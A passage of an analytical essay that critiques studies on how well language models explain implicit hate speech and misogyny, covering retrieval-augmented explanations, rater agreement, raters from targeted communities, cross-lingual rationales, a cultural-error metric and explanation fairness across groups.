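| Missing it | "The tweet criticises immigration policy." | A moderator leaves the tweet up |
| Inventing one | "The tweet calls immigrants criminals." | The author appeals, and is right about the explanation |
| Repeating it as fact | "The tweet is blunt, but illegal immigrants don't belong here." | The platform appears to agree with the tweet |

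A single quality score can hide which error occurred, as with the 0-to-2 scale that Crescenzi and colleagues used for misogynistic posts. In one post, a man complains that his wife gets angry when he calls her a "sandwich making machine". An explanation scores 2 for identifying the stereotype that reduces women to domestic labour, and 1 for noting only that he is disrespectful to his wife. It scores 0 for denying that the post generalises about women, but also for inventing a stereotype, so an average of 0.6 doesn't show whether a model tends to miss stereotypes or invent them.

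The scale doesn't cover whether an explanation repeats the stereotype as fact. The model in that study fills in a field called "implied assumption" with bare statements such as "women are less qualified than men". A platform that displayed such a statement without the field's name would be asserting the stereotype.

### Giving the model background knowledge

Crescenzi and colleagues tested whether reference material helps a model explain implicit misogyny. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,344 English posts from SBIC and Latent Hatred. The model had to generate each post's implied assumption and then classify the post as misogynistic or not.

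For each post, a program searched one of three sources and added what it found to the prompt:

- Wikipedia, mainly for the people and events mentioned in a post
- slang entries from Wiktionary, including the vocabulary of incel forums, where men blame women for their lack of sex
- two academic books, Kate Manne's *Down Girl* and a collection on anti-feminism online

Wikipedia had material for 87.4% of the Italian comments on news stories but only 3.4% of the English posts. The slang dictionary covered 9.7% of the Italian comments and 57.1% of the English posts.

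Two of the researchers then rated explanations of 100 posts in each language. The table shows recall (the share of misogynistic posts the model detected), the average score for how well the text and evidence supported the explanations, and how often the raters chose each kind of explanation as the best. The Italian recall figures are for prompts in Italian.

| | Italian: recall | Italian: support | Italian: chosen | English: recall | English: support | English: chosen |
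|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.865 | 0.59 | 22% | 0.966 | 1.35 | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 0.881 | 0.66 | 24% | 0.962 | 1.08 | 36% |
| Slang | 0.916 | 0.77 | 26% | 0.806 | 1.30 | 50% |
| Feminist books | 0.923 | 0.93 | 41% | 0.723 | 1.36 | 54% |

In Italian, retrieval improved almost everything, and the feminist books helped most. Even with the books, the average support score stayed below 1, the score for a vague or incomplete explanation.

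In English, recall fell from 0.966 to 0.723 with the books, yet raters chose the explanations written with them most often. This can happen because the raters judged the assumption the model wrote, not its verdict, and a model can describe an insult correctly and then call it harmless. The program found a relevant passage for only 40.8% of posts, so the drop is concentrated in those. If recall stayed at 0.966 for the rest, it fell to about 0.37 for the posts that got a passage. The prompts for the different sources also differed in wording and worked examples, so the retrieved text may not be the only cause.

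Recall does not measure how often a model finds misogyny where there is none. Every post in both datasets is misogynistic, so a model that always answered "yes" would score a perfect 1. The Italian gains could mean that the model got better at recognizing misogyny, or only that the background text on femicide and feminism made it more likely to answer "yes" to any post. Testing the model on harmless comments as well would have shown which explanation was right.

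The raters' preference for retrieval is also weaker than it looks from the raw counts. When they had a clear favourite, they chose an explanation written with retrieval in 88 Italian cases and one written without it in 18. In English, the split was 86 to 27. Each explanation written without retrieval competed with up to three written with it, so raters choosing at random would have picked one written with retrieval about 70% of the time in Italian and 67% in English. The actual figures are 83% and 76%. In English, the support scores do not differ significantly between explanations written with and without retrieval.

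Two posts about "roasties", an incel insult for women, show that a dictionary definition can improve a model's explanation but isn't always enough. One post asks why roasties "wear the mask". Without retrieval, the model explained roasties as something women wear. With the dictionary entry, it correctly explained that the post was about women and makeup. The other post mocks a "roastie" who thinks women can be "fa", short for "forever alone". The joke depends on the incel belief that any woman can easily find a partner. The model had the definition of "roastie", but its explanation was about promiscuity. A rater who had looked up the same word might have accepted that explanation.

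### What agreement after discussion means

After the two raters discussed their disagreements and clarified the guidelines, their kappa for support rose from 0.505 to 0.925 in Italian and from 0.454 to 0.702 in English. Some rise was to be expected, because the raters reopened only the disputed cases and so could gain agreements but not lose any. Suppose two raters use three scores equally often and start with a kappa of 0.5, which means they agree on two-thirds of the items. If they rescored the remaining third at random, they would agree on a third of those, and kappa would rise to 0.67. Starting from 0.454, random rescoring would raise kappa to about 0.64. The Italian kappa of 0.925 is far above what random rescoring would produce, but the English kappa of 0.702 is only a little above it.

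Discussion can still improve ratings. If only one rater knows the Cecchettin case, a short conversation can correct a mistake that the other wouldn't catch by rereading. High agreement afterwards shows that two people can apply the clarified guidelines in the same way to cases they have just discussed.

The two raters' agreement doesn't show that their shared reading is right. The master's student may have deferred to the more senior rater. Both are women, which matters for posts about women, but both also worked on the study, and discussion won't reveal a blind spot they share.

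The initial Italian kappa of 0.505 is slightly puzzling. The paper's separate kappas for the explanations from each source range from 0.65 to 0.71, and an overall kappa would normally fall within that range. The two sets of figures may come from different stages of the rating.

### Three students and 150 memes

*Demystifying Hateful Content* presents IntMeme, a system that writes an interpretation of a meme and uses it to decide whether the meme is hateful. Three university students rated interpretations of 150 hateful memes from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including cultural relevance, meaning how well an interpretation fits the meme's cultural context. The paper reports no expertise among the raters beyond proficiency in English.

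Cultural relevance averaged 3.38, compared with 3.78 for clarity. For 63 of the 150 memes, the students' average for cultural relevance was 3 or lower. The paper doesn't report how closely the students agreed, so an average of 3 could mean that all three found an interpretation mediocre, or that one recognised a reference the others missed.

The students did two practice rounds to align their standards, and 15 control questions each paired a meme with an interpretation that didn't belong to it. These controls catch raters who aren't paying attention, but they don't test cultural knowledge, because anyone can see that a paragraph about guns doesn't belong with a photo of a parade.

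A harder control would use an interpretation that is nearly right, such as one in the paper. The meme shows a crowd with rainbow flags and the question of when you last saw "so many mentally ill people on a street". IntMeme's interpretation mentions the flags but concludes that the meme stigmatises people with mental disorders. The interpretation is fluent, is critical of prejudice and names a group that does face stigma, but it misses the stereotype that LGBTQ people are mentally ill.

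Most students would probably catch that mistake, because the rainbow flag is famous, but they would be less likely to catch a similar one about a local politician or a religious minority they know little about. Three students can therefore confirm that an interpretation makes sense to educated English speakers, but not that it is culturally accurate. Checking cultural accuracy would require raters who know the background of each meme. With 150 assorted memes, that probably means different raters for different memes.

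### Raters from the targeted group

One remedy is to ask the people a post is about. Their ratings differ from other people's, but the direction of the difference varies by group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group found content about Asians less toxic than Asian raters did, but found content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women more toxic than members of those groups did. The paper suggests that heightened sensitivity towards these groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate harm. It calls the two kinds of disagreement "missed harm" and "amplified harm", terms that treat the targeted group's judgment as the standard.

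Dialect can have a similar effect. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), people labeled the emotions in tweets, some of them in African American English. Raters from the community generally saw more emotion than outsiders did, but outsiders saw disgust more often in tweets with a lot of dialect. An explanation that calls such a tweet hostile could therefore look right to an outsider and wrong to someone who speaks the dialect.

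However, members of a group often disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to show solidarity. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each person labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own community. Agreement was barely better than chance, with an alpha of 0.15 for the slur against gay men, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

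The posts were hard to judge partly because they didn't reveal who had written them. A sentence that is a greeting from a friend can be an insult from a stranger. But knowing the speaker's identity doesn't seem to make raters agree. On whether to report a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 when the author was assumed to belong to the group and 0.15 when not. In interviews, the raters described widely different personal histories with these words.

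The raters had no training and came from one profession, and there were fewer than ten for each slur, so the exact figures could easily change. The result is still a problem for anyone who plans to use a few members of a community as the gold standard, because when alpha is 0.06, the majority verdict of six people depends heavily on which six took part. It is also a problem for judging explanations, because a rater who sees only the text can't tell whether "The author uses a slur to demean gay men" is correct or whether the text was a joke between friends.

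### Is disagreement an error or information?

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, describe two views of disagreement among raters. On the prescriptive view, raters should apply a written rule, so disagreement means that either the rule is unclear or someone has made a mistake, and the right response is training and discussion. On the perspectivist view, people in different social positions can legitimately read the same post differently, so researchers should keep all the answers instead of taking a majority vote.

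Each view has a strong practical argument. A platform has to either remove a post or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect the same decision from every moderator. But moderators can all apply a rule the same way and still be wrong about a community that had no part in writing it.

Munir and colleagues also asked 104 people to rate the harm of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. Half had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated, and half were recruited for not having it. The researchers wrote the posts so that personal experience would be likely to change how people read them, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61).

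The ratings did change when some participants first talked to a chatbot about their own lives in relation to the topic. The chatbot turned the conversation into a short first-person account, which they could reread as they worked. These participants gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 compared with 2.78, and agreed with each other less, with an alpha of 0.066 compared with 0.111.

The chatbot may simply have signalled to participants that the researchers wanted higher ratings. Munir and colleagues reply that such a signal would have pushed everyone's ratings the same way and raised agreement. But if only some participants took the hint, their ratings would have moved away from everyone else's and agreement would have fallen. The paper also reports the fall in agreement for the religion and gender posts but not for the immigration posts, which more than half of the participants rated.

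Low agreement doesn't show which of the two views is right, since careless rating and sincere differences both produce it. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help tell them apart, because someone who gives the same unusual answer twice probably means it.

It also helps to separate an explanation's factual claims from its judgments of harm. If a rater is wrong about whether "roastie" refers to women or whether Giulia Cecchettin was murdered, discussion or a search can fix the error, but nobody can look up how much a reclaimed slur hurts the people who read it. Raters could settle the facts together and then record their judgments of harm separately, by community. If they discuss both at once and their agreement is then reported as a single kappa, the score doesn't distinguish mistakes they corrected from differences they gave up for the sake of agreement.

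### When the explanation is in another language

Researchers have looked for automatic measures that could detect a loss of cultural meaning. The clearest candidate comes from *Lost in Interpretation*, which compared explanations in a post's own language with explanations in English. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, classified posts from HateXplain that had been translated into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. For each post, they also copied out the words that supported their decision and wrote an explanation. The copied words were always in the language of the post.

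The table shows how well the copied words overlapped with the human rationales, measured as F1:

| Language of the post | Qwen: explains in that language | Qwen: explains in English | Llama: explains in that language | Llama: explains in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.274 | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.256 |
| Hindi | 0.354 | 0.290 | 0.221 | 0.261 |
| Arabic | 0.284 | 0.299 | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Bengali | 0.359 | 0.280 | 0.277 | 0.254 |

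For Bengali, explaining in English lowered the overlap for both models. For Hindi, it lowered Qwen's overlap but raised Llama's. BERTScore moved in the same direction as the overlap in all eight comparisons. The two measures correlated at 0.88 across the paper's three tasks and at 0.84 on hate speech.

The paper attributes the losses to slang and culturally specific expressions that don't carry over into English. In one example, a Chinese post uses a slur, calls a group trash and tells them to leave the city. Llama quoted the slur when it explained its decision in Chinese, but quoted only the words about trash and leaving when it explained in English. Masking the slur and the word "trash" changed its decision, while masking the words it quoted for the English explanation did not.

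In that example, an automatic measure detected the loss of a culturally important word, but it only compared the copied words with the human rationale and did not evaluate the English explanation. A model could copy the slur and explain it wrongly, and neither BERTScore nor the overlap would change.

The posts are also machine translations of English ones, and the researchers transferred the human rationales to the translations by matching word positions. Translating an insult from an American forum doesn't make it part of Bengali culture, so the study tests how models handle Bengali text, not whether they understand what people in Dhaka or Kolkata find insulting. And the overlap rose in four of the eight comparisons, which would be unexpected if cultural meaning were generally lost.

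Results were more consistent for causal grounding, the share of decisions that changed when the researchers masked the copied words. It fell in all eight comparisons, from 71% to 52% for Qwen in Chinese but only from 82% to 80% for Llama in Hindi. A moderation team that reads English summaries of foreign-language posts may therefore see evidence that mattered less to the decision.

### A metric for cultural errors

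*ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to find cultural errors directly. The metric takes an instruction and the text written in response, then lists each error with its location, type, severity and an explanation. For instance, the claim that no Germans like schnitzel counts as an overgeneralisation. Each minor error lowers the score by one point and each major error by five.

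To train it, the researchers collected about 19,000 correct examples from nine existing tests of cultural knowledge and paired them with wrong versions. Some wrong versions used the incorrect options from multiple-choice questions, and another language model made the rest by inserting errors into correct text. On a test set in which half the examples had errors, its best version was right about 80% of the time, more than ten percentage points better than GPT-5.

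Four people checked 100 of the examples with inserted errors. For the 80 English ones, all three assigned raters agreed in 94% of cases that the example contained a real cultural error, and in 61% that the marked words covered only the error. The raters could see the original, correct text and were told to look up any culture they didn't know, so their ratings are more trustworthy than the students' ratings of memes. But they mainly confirm that the training data contains real errors, and don't show that the metric would find the mistakes people and models make in ordinary writing.

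Its error rate would also be a problem in practice. With errors taken from multiple-choice questions, the best version caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged 13% of correct texts. If a platform checked 1,000 explanations and 100 contained a cultural error, the metric would flag 72 of those along with 117 correct ones, so most flagged explanations would be correct.

Using it on hate speech explanations raises further difficulties:

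- It counts errors in the instruction as well as in the response. If the instruction contains a hateful post, the stereotype in the post could cost points however good the explanation is. This resembles the penalty that two reward models gave to explanations for naming a stereotype.
- It did no better than chance at irony when the researchers left the irony dataset out of its training, and much implicit hate is ironic.
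- For some questions, it treats the most common answer in a country's opinion surveys as correct. In one example, the text answers a survey question for Malaysia with "Not well at all", and the metric marks this as an error because most people chose "Not too well".

The last of these uses a metric that counts a minority opinion as an error, which assumes one answer to the dispute about disagreement. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge this as a bias towards the majority view. For hate speech, the people who hold the minority opinion are often members of the group under attack.

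### Comparing explanations across groups

A different check is whether a model explains its decisions equally well for everyone. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. The prompts in each pair stated the same decision and differed only in a detail that signalled a person's group, usually a name. Veldanda compared the explanations on length, number of reasons, positive or negative tone, hedging, language difficulty, and how much they changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision.

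All the measures showed highly significant differences. For example, the two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average. But the study tested whether the average gap was above zero, regardless of which explanation was longer, and any variation makes such a gap positive. If a model wrote 100 words for Emily and 130 for Anne, two names from the same group, that would also count as a gap of 30 without suggesting discrimination. Same-group pairs would have shown how much variation is normal, but the study describes no such comparison.

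The results that show the direction of a difference are more informative but much weaker. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer separate reasons than those for Christians in 62% of pairs, but this result comes from only eight scenarios, each given to five models.

Veldanda leaves human ratings to future work, so it is unknown whether readers would notice these differences or consider them unfair. The study also does not check factual correctness, because that would require expert annotators or known answers.

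For hate speech, that omission would matter more than any of the measured differences. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a hateful post changes the correct explanation, because people hold different stereotypes about the two groups and those stereotypes have different histories. A model could write explanations of the same length and tone for both posts and still get one of the stereotypes wrong.
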